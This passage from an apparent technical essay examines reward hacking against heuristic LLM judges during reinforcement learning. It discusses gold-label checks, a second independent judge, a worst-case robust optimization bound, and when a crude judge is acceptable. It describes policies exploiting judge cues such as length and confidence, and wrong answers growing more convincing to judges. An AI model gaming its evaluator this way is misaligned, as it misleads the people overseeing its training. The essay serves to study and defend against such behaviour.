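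The average gold score is worth monitoring throughout. Reinforcement learning does more than reweight existing responses, so quality could fall even when the covariance suggests it should rise.

A second judge can help decide when to collect gold labels, since it can score every batch. It should rely on different evidence from the first. If the first judge reads an answer and rates it, the second might solve the problem independently or run the code. Gold labels on ordinary outputs can show whether the two judges make different mistakes. When the first judge's scores rise and the second's don't, the team should run the next gold check early. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence, because in Zhou's experiments wrong answers became more convincing to judges from several model families at once. The second judge also must not be used in the reward or to choose checkpoints, or the policy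 will start to adapt to it too.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to train a policy that does acceptably even if the judge's errors are as harmful as its known correlation with quality allows. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible true reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards.

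Let $m$ be the proxy's gain in standard deviations and $\chi^2$ the divergence defined earlier. The smallest possible change in quality, also in standard deviations, is

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. The change in the policy has one component of length $m$ that raises the proxy and another of length $\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$ that does not affect it. Quality has a component of size $r$ in the proxy's direction and one of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in an unknown direction. In the worst case, that unknown direction is opposite to the second component of the policy's change.

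This guarantee is tighter than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. For best-of-16 with normal data and $r=0.3$, it limits the possible loss to 1.4 standard deviations instead of 2.7. But both formulas guarantee an improvement exactly when $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the tighter one doesn't make a weak judge any more likely to meet that condition.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including language model training. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on the true reward. Their method optimizes the worst case, so its advantage there is less surprising than its performance on the true reward. Because they did not know $r$ in advance, they trained policies with several values of $r$ and kept the policy with the best worst-case result.

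A developer could estimate $r$ from gold labels on a sample of the reference policy's outputs. The estimate would stay relevant throughout training because the guarantee always refers to that policy. However, the sample can miss rare responses. If a sample from the three-answer example contained no padded answers, the estimate would be $r=1$, which removes the penalty from the formula, and the method would then simply maximize length. Like the earlier bound, the guarantee also doesn't cover responses that the reference policy could never produce.

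### The case for tolerance and the case against

The main argument for tolerating a heuristic judge is that people can't grade everything. A training run with 500 steps and 512 responses per step produces 256,000 responses. Ten gold checks of 310 responses each would cover only 1.2% of them and, at ten minutes per response, take people more than 500 hours. The judge can score all 256,000. Automated evaluation also takes compute, however. In Wahi's largest run, writing and reviewing the prompt edits took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluations took about 45 million.

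The other argument for tolerating a heuristic judge is that even a crude one can move a policy from thin answers to informative ones early in training, as in the first part of Gao and colleagues' curves. A team that stops optimizing in time keeps that improvement. Waiting for an unbiased judge would mean giving it up, and nobody has such a judge for most open-ended tasks.

Evidence about a judge becomes outdated as the policy changes. One of Wang's policies got halfway to fooling its judge completely in about 26 steps, so a check every 50 steps would have come too late. Retraining the judge on newer outputs starts the process again, and correcting one cue can strengthen another, as when expressed confidence increased after Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.

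Whether a heuristic judge can be tolerated depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether trustworthy gold labels exist. A judge that slightly prefers long restaurant recommendations can do little damage, even if people rarely check it. One that rewards confident medical advice needs frequent checks by people who can tell whether the advice is right. They also need enough time, because evaluators with only a few minutes per answer were easy to mislead in Wen and colleagues' experiments. If nobody can reliably grade the outputs, a team has no way to know when to stop training. The team can still use the judge to sort outputs for human review, where a person sees the response before anyone acts on the score.
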